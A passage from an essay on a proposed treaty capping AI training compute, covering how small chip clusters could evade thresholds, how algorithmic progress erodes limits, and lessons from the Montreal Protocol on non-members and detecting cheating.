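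which is half the size of run that the treaty would ban. A cheat would need hundreds of chips to reach the limit within a month or so. But the same 16 chips would pass 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty would require approval, in about a week.

The limit would also become weaker as methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after two years what now takes 8 × 10²⁴. The treaty would therefore ban some research as well. This ban would be the hardest part to verify, because people can come up with a better training method without a large facility.

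The Montreal Protocol shows how a treaty can deal with countries that stay out. Its members banned imports of CFCs from non-members, so a country that refused to join lost customers instead of gaining them, and eventually every member of the United Nations ratified it. An AI treaty could refuse chips to countries outside it. That would give most countries a strong incentive to join, though a weaker one to a country that could make its own chips.

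Members of the Montreal Protocol later had to deal with cheating. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Scientists could detect the cheating because anyone with the right instruments can measure the gas in the air, but detection took about six years. A developer could finish a hidden, forbidden training run in a few months, long before a check that slow would find it.
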